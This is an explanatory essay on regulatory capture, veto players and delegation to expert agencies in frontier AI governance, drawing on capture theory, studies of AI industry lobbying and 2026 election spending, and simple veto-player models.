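# Veto points, expert agencies and regulatory capture in the governance of frontier AI

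## What are capture, veto points and expert agencies?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Economists and political scientists have studied it since the mid-twentieth century in industries such as railways, broadcasting, airlines and banking. It is now a concern in the governance of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models. Laws often identify these "frontier developers" by the amount of computation used in training, commonly with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

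People who worry about capture disagree about which form of government resists it better. Some would divide power among many actors who can each block a change. Others would give it to an expert agency, a public body with specialist staff and legal power over an industry.

Suppose US law requires developers to test each new model, before release, for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and one developer wants the requirement dropped or rewritten. If Congress wrote the test into a statute, the developer must persuade the House, the Senate and the president to change it. If Congress told an agency to decide which tests to require, the developer can focus on the agency's leaders and staff, who can loosen the standard, read it narrowly or fail to enforce it. That leaves fewer people to persuade, but they may know the subject well and be harder to mislead. While the requirement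 was still a bill, the developer would have needed only one ally in the right place, such as a committee chair who declined to schedule a vote.

### Capture and its two directions

The modern theory of capture begins with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. The state has a power to coerce that no firm shares, and an industry with enough political strength will try to use it. Stigler listed four things the industry might seek: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products or in favour of complementary ones, and fixed prices. He thought control of entry appealed most because an industry has to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer. The Civil Aeronautics Board, then the federal airline regulator, had not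 allowed any new trunk airlines since it was created in 1938.

Stigler also tested his theory statistically, using the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, so he expected stricter limits where the average rail haul was short, and he found this pattern. Rail haul, the number of trucks on farms and the quality of the roads together accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. As Daniel Carpenter and David Moss point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), state legislatures set most of those limits, so one of the founding examples of capture does not involve a captured agency.

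Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, observe that the phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in Stigler's article. Later readers have objected that the article overgeneralizes. An otherwise appreciative assessment in the online magazine ProMarket singles out the words "as a rule" as an overclaim. Stigler's method is also a problem. He proposed to infer a regulation's purpose from its effects by looking at who gains, but almost any regulation leaves somebody better off, whatever its purpose.

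Carpenter and Moss therefore set a stricter standard. On their definition, capture is the result or process by which regulation, in law or in application, moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

- set out an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
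- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry meant to cause the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A famous letter illustrates how hard it is to prove capture. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national railway regulator in the US. Olney wrote that the older such a commission became, the more it would incline to the railways' view. Scholars have long quoted the letter as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it records only a prediction by a man with a stake in the matter, and does not show what the commission later did.

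An industry can capture its regulator in many ways. Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed models of several, including the revolving door (the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it regulates), lobbying with information, and coercive pressure. Dal Bó found little evidence on the causes and consequences of capture. Some years later, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter still considered that judgement broadly correct.

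Capture can make rules stricter or laxer. Entry-barrier capture makes rules costly in ways that protect established firms from rivals. A licence for AI models with paperwork that only the largest developers could afford might be an example, if those developers had lobbied for it to keep rivals out. Weakening capture, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive", makes rules or enforcement laxer, or prevents rules altogether. One tool for this is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to federally chartered institutions. Preemption does not always weaken rules, because floor preemption leaves stricter state laws in force.

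Stigler's generation worried mostly about entry barriers, but Moss and Carpenter think industry now probably pushes to reduce regulation much more often than to expand it, particularly since the growth of health, safety and environmental law. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and in most of them the experts likewise feared weak regulation or none. In one example, companies had pressed for a higher computing threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

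Capture varies in severity as well as direction. Moss and Carpenter call it "strong" if the regulation's net benefit would be large enough to justify it without capture, but is too small once the loss from capture is subtracted. The public would then do better to scrap or replace the regulation. Capture is "weak" if the regulation remains worth keeping despite the loss. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, and regard repair as the usual remedy.

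Wei and colleagues treat some industry participation in regulation as inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives officials technical knowledge they lack. A firm that persuades an agency to replace a useless test with a better one has influenced policy without capturing it. A bad rule that officials devised on their own is a failure, but not capture. It is hard to judge whether a policy reflects capture because people disagree about what the public interest in AI requires. The interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

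### Veto points and veto players

A rule that lasts for years with little opposition may look captured when it is only hard to change. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi noted that large firms had stopped asking for changes to American limits on cotton dust once they complied with them, presumably because the cost of compliance kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss answer that the same stability could come from inertia, public support or the many stages at which American lawmaking can stall.

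A veto point is a stage at which someone can stop a proposed change, such as a committee, a second chamber or an executive's signature. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo, the policy that stays in force without a new agreement. George Tsebelis, who introduced the term "veto player", counts three for ordinary American legislation in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000): the House, the Senate and the president, though two-thirds majorities in both chambers can override the president. Britain has one, the governing party. Ellen Immergut stresses in *Political Institutions* (2010) that veto points do not block laws by themselves; opponents use them to do so. Who those opponents are and what they want matter as much as the number of veto points.

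Party control changes how much each veto point counts. Government is divided when different parties control the executive and at least one legislative chamber. When one party holds the presidency and both chambers, the theory in its simplest form counts the three as a single player, since they should have no reason to block each other. Tsebelis still counts three players in the United States, because parties there cannot rely on their own members' votes. He says the distance between the players is smaller under one-party control than under divided government.

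Large changes to the status quo are less likely when there are more veto players and their preferences are further apart. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) declines to call this stability good or bad in itself, because whether people want the status quo to be hard to change depends on whether they like it.

### Delegation and insulation

A legislature delegates when it gives an agency the power to make or apply rules. Some reasons for doing so are unrelated to capture. Legislators lack the time and knowledge to set the details of a drug trial or a reactor inspection, and they cannot pass a new statute whenever those details go out of date. Delegation can also bypass veto players. Tsebelis gives the example of American monetary policy, which Congress gave to an independent agency so that routine decisions would not need the agreement of the House, Senate and president.

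An agency with this much power attracts pressure from both politicians and firms. Features that shield it from pressure, such as fixed terms for its leaders, protected funding and limits on dismissal, are called insulation. A feature that works against one source of pressure may do little against another. A commissioner whom the president cannot dismiss may still hope for a job with a company the commission regulates, and an agency funded by industry fees depends on the firms it oversees for money instead of on Congress.

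### From a bill to an enforced rule

The imagined test for biological-weapons risk could begin with a bill in Congress that delegates the setting of safety tests for frontier models to an agency. The bill would first have to get past several veto points. Committees in the House and the Senate consider it, and either committee can let it die. Each chamber must then pass it. In the Senate, opponents of most bills can prolong debate until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it, which lets a minority block the bill. The two chambers must also agree on identical text, which for major bills often means a conference committee with members from both. The bill then becomes law if the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

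If the bill survives all this, Congress makes the first delegation of power through the statute. The statute might require the agency to mandate "adequate" testing of models that pose "severe" risks, and let the agency decide what those words mean. Rules that an agency makes under such a grant have the force of law. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* explains that Congress has for that reason also passed statutes to control how agencies make them. The most important is the Administrative Procedure Act.

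Agency staff draft a proposed rule, and the agency's leaders approve it or send it back. According to *Federal Rulemaking Process*, by the federal firearms and explosives bureau (ATF), the draft then goes to the White House, where the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews it. OIRA can delay or return a draft, which makes it a veto point inside the executive branch. President Reagan centralised this review in 1981. President Clinton's 1993 order kept much of it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021), but originally exempted independent regulatory agencies.

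The agency then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2014), the notice must cite the agency's legal authority and give either the terms of the proposed rule or its subject. Anyone may comment. The developer might submit its own test results and argue that the proposed standard is unworkable, while a university laboratory or a rival firm might submit results that contradict the developer's. Commenters have no veto, so the agency can adopt the final rule over their objections.

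A court can still strike the rule down, for instance because it exceeds the powers in the statute, violates a constitutional right or breaks the required procedure. Congress can amend or repeal it, but only by taking a new bill through the same veto points. The staff who enforce the rule choose which developers to inspect, what counts as a pass and when to seek a penalty, so discretion is exercised by people further removed from the legislature that granted it. Some proposals for AI would move this discretion outside government, to independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that government licenses to assess a developer's safety measures.

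### How the two arrangements overlap

An expert agency cannot exist until a statute has passed the veto points, and once it exists, the president, the courts and Congress continue to constrain it. Veto points also affect how much freedom the agency has. If officials interpret a statute in a way that one veto player likes and another dislikes, the legislature will struggle to overrule them. Tsebelis concludes that bureaucrats have more room to interpret the law when there are many veto players. He cites Susanne Lohmann, who found that the German central bank became more independent when opposing majorities held the two houses of parliament. By contrast, the political scientist Terry Moe expected rival politicians who distrust each other to write long, detailed statutes to restrict an agency. Both can happen, because legislators who agree on the details can bind an agency closely, while those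 who agree only that some law is needed tend to pass a vague one and leave the rest to officials.

The choice between veto points and expert agencies is therefore one of degree. Legislators must decide how much discretion to give an agency and how many actors should be able to block a change. A statute could list the required tests and leave an agency only to check compliance, or it could state a general duty and let the agency write the rest of the rules. Under either statute, one body or five could have the power to block a revision.

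### What is particular about frontier AI

Several features of frontier AI bear on that choice. There are few firms, so they can organise more easily than the public can. Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this old argument to AI and expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them. Much of the expertise is also private. Developers know best how they trained their models and what they found in internal tests, so a regulator has to get that knowledge from them or build its own. Moss and Carpenter, drawing on Nolan McCarty's work on complex industries such as finance, warn that even a well-meaning regulator may come to rely on industry for information. Splitting the job among several agencies could make this worse by leaving each with less capacity.

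The technology also changes quickly. Dickinson argues that regulators will set rules before the questions are settled, and that rulemaking now involves so much procedure that agencies avoid updating their rules. He would rely instead on general law, such as liability for harm, and let courts adapt it case by case. Rapid change also causes problems for veto points, because a policy that suited last year's models can stop suiting this year's even though no one voted to change it.

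Finally, the possible harms include catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone release a pathogen or disable a power grid. Courts mostly act after the event, when the losses may exceed anything a company could pay in damages. This weakens the case for waiting and makes capture that loosens regulation especially harmful. Entry barriers remain a danger, since a firm that wants protection from rivals can cite the same catastrophes when it asks for a licence that only it can afford.

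## How do AI firms influence their regulation, and when is it capture?

AI companies try to influence regulation by lobbying officials, paying for election campaigns, commenting on draft policies, funding research and promoting their own account of the technology's risks. Most of this is legal and common in other industries, so it does not show capture on its own. Dickinson cites Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) for the view that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes rapidly, the expertise is private and the industry is concentrated in a few firms. Several research groups have looked at how firms use the opportunity these conditions give them.

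### Channels of influence

The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 were congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and think-tank researchers, and none then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a list of possible channels of influence, could add to it, and said which ones mattered most in AI policy at the time. Wei and colleagues reported these six most often:

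| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, jobs and access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
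| Status | Benefiting from officials' deference to prominent executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing journalists or paying for coverage | 7 |

Interviewees described companies setting the agenda, for example by telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. Some also worried that laws would be modeled on voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important, though another expected them to become so.

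Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said AI developers had not yet commercialised their products well enough to want protection from rivals. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. The first reason is much less convincing now. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

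Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy already reflected capture. No government in the US, the UK or the EU was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI, so the experts had little enforcement to judge. Their answers show which channels of influence informed outsiders had noticed, but not how well each one worked.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 27 "capture mechanisms" in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, pressure through the market, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Seven experts compiled the list by meeting weekly for ten months to discuss news reports on AI regulation, then combining their notes with research on industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals.

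They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection the experts had built. The other 75 were Reuters articles from the months around three global AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The team sampled these from 181 articles, which it had selected from 24,629 search results by source, title and relevance. Two researchers coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

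The final count was 249 instances. The most frequent groups were influence over public debate and evasion of the law, which covers companies that ignore antitrust, privacy, copyright or labour laws or interpret them in contentious ways. In 49 articles the researchers also found arguments that served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or is red tape (15).

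Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. The frequencies they report depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those from the experts' collection but only 3% of those from Reuters. News reports also cover public events, such as lawsuits and speeches, more than private meetings. The evasion group is another problem, because a company that breaks copyright law has not changed the law. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, its conduct becomes capture only if the company also acts to weaken the law or its enforcement.

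### Evidence in public comments

Public comments offer a more direct record, since companies write them to influence a particular decision. Some scholars fear "information capture", where well-resourced participants gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than officials can assess. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 40 federal dockets on AI, the public files for proposed rules and requests for information. Each docket had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The team removed comments under two pages, near-copies from mass campaigns and unusable files, which reduced the set from 13,698 comments to 2,664.

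The researchers used a language model to extract every source cited in each comment, and checked the model's accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal citations, government resources and websites, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

Comments from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Only private individuals cited less than businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues see little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

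Industry appears to cite sources more readily when trade associations are included. The associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, and government sources at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms argue informally while their associations make the legal case. Self-citation did not follow sector lines. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them produced 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

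Counting citations can miss the information advantage that matters most in frontier AI. A developer describing its own unpublished tests may cite nothing, yet be the only party able to say what the tests found. Tran and colleagues also could not measure whether any comment changed a decision, because many of the dockets have not produced a rule. Research on other federal rules is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite studies that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, but they also cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases Love found where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change.

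### Lobbying and election money

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, 307 lobbyists worked for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, or more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026).

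The newer companies are catching up. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) put first-quarter spending at $1.6 million for Anthropic and $1 million for OpenAI, both records at the time. In the third quarter, the latest with published totals, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $2.15 million, according to federal filings reported in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to $5.79 million, but the watchdog Project On Government Oversight published a total of about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting differences, because Nvidia reports under a tax-code definition of lobbying and the other two under the lobbying statute.

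Older technology companies have spent at this level for years. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021 and Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. The topics listed in OpenAI's filings included cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Those in Anthropic's included export controls and a bill on who pays for data centres' electricity. Companies need not state in a filing whether they wanted a bill passed, changed or stopped, so rising spending could reflect pressure for stricter rules, laxer ones or subsidies.

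Election spending reveals more about which policies AI funders want, because two AI-funded networks supported opposing ones in the 2026 midterms. Both worked largely through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which favours light federal regulation, launched in August 2025. Its $125 million came from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Scripps News reported that Public First Action, part of a rival network that favours stricter rules, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) noted that Anthropic prohibited a nonprofit in that network from spending Anthropic's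 money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million.

Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, so its record is less impressive than it looks. Just before the election, Sledge calculated from federal records that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers thought the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

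Other totals are larger because they count different things. Campaign Legal Center calculated that AI developers and a few leading individuals had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reported that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mostly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife Anna gave $50 million. These sums overlap with one another and with the networks' spending, so adding them would count some money twice. Meta concentrated on the states. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Meta planned to put $20 million into a California super PAC and $45 million into another group for state contests.

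### Preventing rules or shutting out rivals?

Critics of this spending disagree about what the companies want from it. Many accuse the industry of trying to prevent regulation, which would be weakening capture. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability, according to Infobae. That is too sweeping, because Public First outspent its rival. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made the narrower claim that companies were lobbying for government support as much as against regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

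Leading the Future denies that it opposes all rules. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told the Los Angeles Times that it supports policymakers who want "a smart national regulatory framework for AI". An affiliated group announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal standard that would preempt state laws. Such a standard would weaken regulation only if it protected the public less than the state laws it replaced.

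The opposite accusation is that Anthropic and OpenAI want rules their rivals cannot afford. It intensified in September 2026, when Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that the leading companies slow down together and let outside evaluators work inside their offices to verify the slowdown. He also wanted Congress to require transparency and third-party audits. Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law, so he asked the government to mediate or at least enable their discussions. Within a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed his company to the same arrangement for evaluators.

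David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that the companies wanted to form a cartel, and he questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator that Amodei had named. He wrote that if the companies insisted on their own regulatory framework, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture". The conservative commentator Erick Erickson made the same accusation in a column for Townhall. He disclosed that Anthropic's model Claude had written most of it. The column argues that a large company can absorb the fixed cost of an audit but a start-up cannot. Legal liability, which Amodei's essay did not propose, would instead grow with the harm a product could do.

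The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes a similar case without accusing anyone of bad faith. It relies on Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after the Baptists who thought drinking was wrong and the bootleggers who sold alcohol illegally, both of whom gained from bans on alcohol. In its account, sincere safety advocates are the Baptists and established AI developers are the bootleggers. R Street thinks the developers have a motive to favour rules with high compliance costs, because such rules would ease the fierce competition they face. Five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023.

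This argument explains why a company might want a barrier, but it does not show that any company sought one. R Street holds that the result is the same as if industry had lobbied for the rules directly, which may be true for consumers. But for Carpenter and Moss, capture requires intent and action by the industry, so a law that safety advocates won by themselves would not count, even if it helped Anthropic. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), though it opposes a central AI regulator, notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. It expects at least as much pressure from professions that AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers and doctors.

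The effect on rivals would depend on who had to comply. A requirement that applied only above a high threshold of training computation would spare most start-ups but burden those trying to reach the frontier. Erickson's column names Meta as the most exposed competitor but also puts its profit last year at over $60 billion, so the cost of an audit would be unlikely to shut it out. A rule restricting the release of open models, which anyone can download and modify, could harm Meta much more. On 29 September Meta joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia in a White House agreement that included external audits, according to Infobae. The agreement was voluntary, so it does not show that Meta would accept the same duty in law.

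Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and investors whose accusations of capture serve their own interests, and they give Andreessen's firm as an example. An investor who would profit from the absence of rules can attack a proposed rule as favoring incumbents. The accusation may still be true, but it needs the same evidence as an accusation against a company that supports regulation.

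### Testing one case for capture

Spending can help show that an industry acted, but Carpenter and Moss's test for capture also requires a refutable account of the public interest, a policy shift away from it, and intent. The campaign against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who ran for Congress, is a good case for this test because both AI networks spent heavily and openly.

Bores was the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) said the bill would require AI companies to publish safety plans and disclose major incidents, and would forbid them to release "high-risk" models. Leading the Future began a multimillion-dollar campaign to defeat Bores while the bill awaited the governor's signature.

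Disclosure rules and limits on release plausibly serve the public interest by protecting people outside an AI company, who bear much of the harm if its model helps someone attack them but cannot inspect its precautions. Evidence could overturn this view, for example by showing that the rules delayed useful models without preventing any incidents. Leading the Future disputed it from the start, arguing that the bill would stall innovation and help China. The Los Angeles Times cited a Pew survey in which 58% of American adults were concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, but public support doesn't establish that a rule serves the public interest.

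Intent and action are much easier to establish. Leading the Future made Bores its first announced target and publicly attacked his bill as an example of the state laws it opposed. Scripps News found that a committee funded mostly by Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him. The donors were investors and executives, and Brockman's gifts did not come from OpenAI. But Wei and colleagues define industry to include the venture capital firms that fund AI developers.

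There is no proof that the campaign against Bores changed policy. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, but his defeat did not repeal New York's AI law. It is also unclear whether the money caused his defeat, because Public First spent $15 million supporting him, almost twice what its rival spent opposing him, according to NDTV Profit. The campaign might still have weakened policy in less visible ways. The governor or legislators might have softened the bill to avoid similar attacks, and drafts and correspondence might show this. Legislators elsewhere might also have dropped their own bills after seeing Bores lose, in which case their sponsorship and voting records might change around June 2026. There is some evidence against such a general deterrent effect, since Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, the architects of major AI laws in Colorado and California, both won seats in Congress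 that November with Public First's help.

On this evidence, the campaign was an attempt to influence AI policy. It would count as attempted weakening capture if the account of the public interest holds up, but it does not yet amount to capture. Sacks's charge against Anthropic and OpenAI also falls short of showing capture, because no law had shifted towards Amodei's proposals when Sacks attacked them. Intent is also harder to establish than in the Bores case, because Leading the Future openly said that it wanted to stop state laws like New York's, whereas neither company has said that it wants audits in order to keep rivals out. Internal documents that discussed the cost to competitors would be strong evidence of that aim, as would lobbying for requirements that added expense for smaller firms without making any model safer.

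## Do veto points block industry, or block regulation?

Leading the Future campaigned against Bores because it wanted fewer state laws on AI. A developer with that aim only has to keep policy as it is, while a developer that wants to repeal a rule, or add one that hurts its rivals, has to change it. Veto points make every change harder, so whether they help or obstruct a developer depends largely on the policy already in force.

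### Which policies can replace the status quo

In Tsebelis's model, each veto player has an ideal policy and prefers whichever of two options lies closer to it. The "winset" is the set of policies that all the veto players prefer to the status quo. If the winset is empty, the policy cannot change.

Suppose the strictness of frontier AI rules is scored from 0 (no rule) to 100 (a ban on training new frontier models), and the status quo is 0. The House's ideal is 40, which might stand for mandatory testing with outside audits. It prefers anything between 0 and 80 to the status quo, because those policies are all closer to its ideal than 0 is. The Senate's ideal is 30, so it accepts anything up to 60. The president's ideal is 10, so the president accepts anything up to 20.

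If the House could legislate alone, any policy up to 80 could replace the status quo. If the Senate must also agree, the limit falls to 60, and if the president must agree too, it falls to 20. Adding a veto player can never widen the range, because the existing players still reject the same policies.

Some extra players don't change the winset. A fourth player with an ideal of 25 would accept anything up to 50, which includes everything the president accepts. Tsebelis describes such a player as "absorbed" by the others. But a fourth player with an ideal of 0 would reject every rule, leaving the winset empty.

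Politicians can sometimes avoid a veto by changing the procedure. When the French president François Mitterrand faced a hostile parliamentary majority, he refused to sign its ordinances. The majority then introduced the same measures as ordinary bills, which he could not veto. The European Community made a more permanent change in 1987, when its member governments began deciding many questions by qualified majority instead of unanimity. Within five years they had passed hundreds of laws to complete the single market.

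The position of the status quo matters as much as the number of players. If the rule in force stood at 30, the president would reject anything stricter and the House would reject anything laxer. Any rule between 10 and 40, the two most distant ideals, would be deadlocked in the same way. A rule at 80 would be much less secure because all three players would prefer something laxer, and veto points protect a strict rule only while at least one veto player wants to keep it.

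In *How Reform Happens*, Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer (2026) tested some of this reasoning on 3,590 attempts to reform business regulation in 189 countries between 2005 and 2022. They separated legal reforms, which need an act of parliament, from technological ones such as online tax filing, which usually need neither a new law nor a minister's decision. In rich countries, 95% of the technological reforms passed, compared with 80% of the legal ones.

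The gap fits the model, although online tax filing also provokes less opposition than a new labour law. The 80% figure probably overstates a typical bill's chances, because Djankov and colleagues counted a reform that failed several times before passing as a single success. The data also exclude ideas that nobody officially proposed. Even so, the results count against the view that vetoes stop reform. Rich countries attempted more reforms than poor ones and passed a higher share of them, perhaps because they are better at compensating people who lose out.

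### The cost of blocking and the cost of enacting

Veto players do not always act on their own preferences, since a developer can try to change their votes. Suppose three veto players would each oppose the developer unless it won them over, which would take 10, 20 and 40 units of money or effort respectively. These could go towards lobbying, campaign spending or preparing a persuasive case.

If no rule is in force and Congress is considering a strict one, the developer can block the bill by winning over only the cheapest player, for 10. To enact a favourable law, such as a licence that its rivals could not afford, it must win over all three players and spend 10 + 20 + 40 = 70. If a strict rule is already in force, repealing it requires a new law, which also costs 70.

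A fourth veto player changes these sums as follows:

| Policy in force | Developer's aim | With three players | With a fourth costing 5 | With a fourth costing 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Block a strict rule | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| No rule | Enact a favourable rule | 70 | 75 | 100 |
| Strict rule | Repeal it | 70 | 75 | 100 |

Adding a veto player always makes it harder to enact a law. It also makes blocking one easier if the new player is easier to win over than all the existing ones; otherwise, blocking is as hard as before. When no rule exists, veto points therefore help prevent entry-barrier capture but create an opportunity for weakening capture. Once a strict rule is in force, they help protect it from repeal.

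The sums depend on some strong assumptions:

- Every veto player starts out opposed to the developer. If one already agrees with it, blocking costs nothing.
- The costs are known, and they stay the same when another player joins.
- The choice is all or nothing, so the developer cannot settle for an amendment.
- Nobody can go round a veto, for instance by overriding the president.
- No rival lobby spends money on the other side.

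The assumption that no one spends against the developer is unrealistic for AI, since Public First outspent Leading the Future in the 2026 midterms. Suppose the developer is willing to spend up to 100, and each unit a safety group spends on a veto player adds one unit to the developer's cost of winning that player. To get a strict bill through, the group has to protect every player, and raising the three costs to 100 would take 90 + 80 + 60 = 230. If the strict rule is already in force, the group only has to raise the total cost of repeal from 70 to 100, which it can do by spending 30 on any one player.

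Equal budgets therefore do not give the two sides equal chances. Rival lobbying can also entrench the status quo without anyone planning it. *Common Agency Lobbying over Coalitions and Policy* (Baron and Hirsch, 2009) models lobbies that try to influence which parties form a governing coalition and then what policy it adopts. In some equilibria, the lobbying preserves the status quo and produces gridlock.

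### Why more vetoes might resist capture

The traditional defence of divided power comes from James Madison. In *Federalist* No. 10 he defined a faction as a majority or minority united by a passion or interest opposed to the rights of other citizens or the good of the community. He argued that a large republic contains so many competing interests that no single one can easily assemble a majority. In No. 51 he added that a government must be obliged "to control itself", and he relied partly on the separation of powers to make it do so.

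Madison worried more about majority factions than minority ones because he thought voters could defeat a minority at the ballot box, though he conceded that it might "clog the administration". AI developers are a minority faction, and if they want to prevent regulation, they only need to clog the government. His argument is stronger against a developer that wants the state to impose something on everyone else.

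Research on the countries that abandoned communism around 1990 offers a more surprising defence of veto points. Early reforms there created groups that profited from half-finished changes and resisted the next step. In *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform*, Gehlbach and Malesky (2010) show formally that more veto players can encourage reform by weakening special interests that prefer an inefficient version of it, because these interests must in effect buy off each player who could reject that version. More veto players also make reforms less likely to be reversed. Gehlbach and Malesky found support for the theory in data from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union.

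The cost example illustrates the toll. Suppose everyone wants Congress to pass a testing law, but one developer wants an exemption for models it uses only inside the company. The exemption is worth 50 to the developer. If only the players who cost 10 and 20 had a veto, the developer could buy the exemption for 30. The third player costs another 40, which brings the total to 70, more than the exemption is worth. The developer gives up, and the law passes without the exemption.

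This works only if the developer cannot stop the whole law or doesn't want to. If it would rather have no law than a law without the exemption, it can block the bill for 10. After communism, many politicians thought the old system was unsustainable, so special interests mostly fought over what should replace it. There is no similar general agreement that frontier AI must be regulated.

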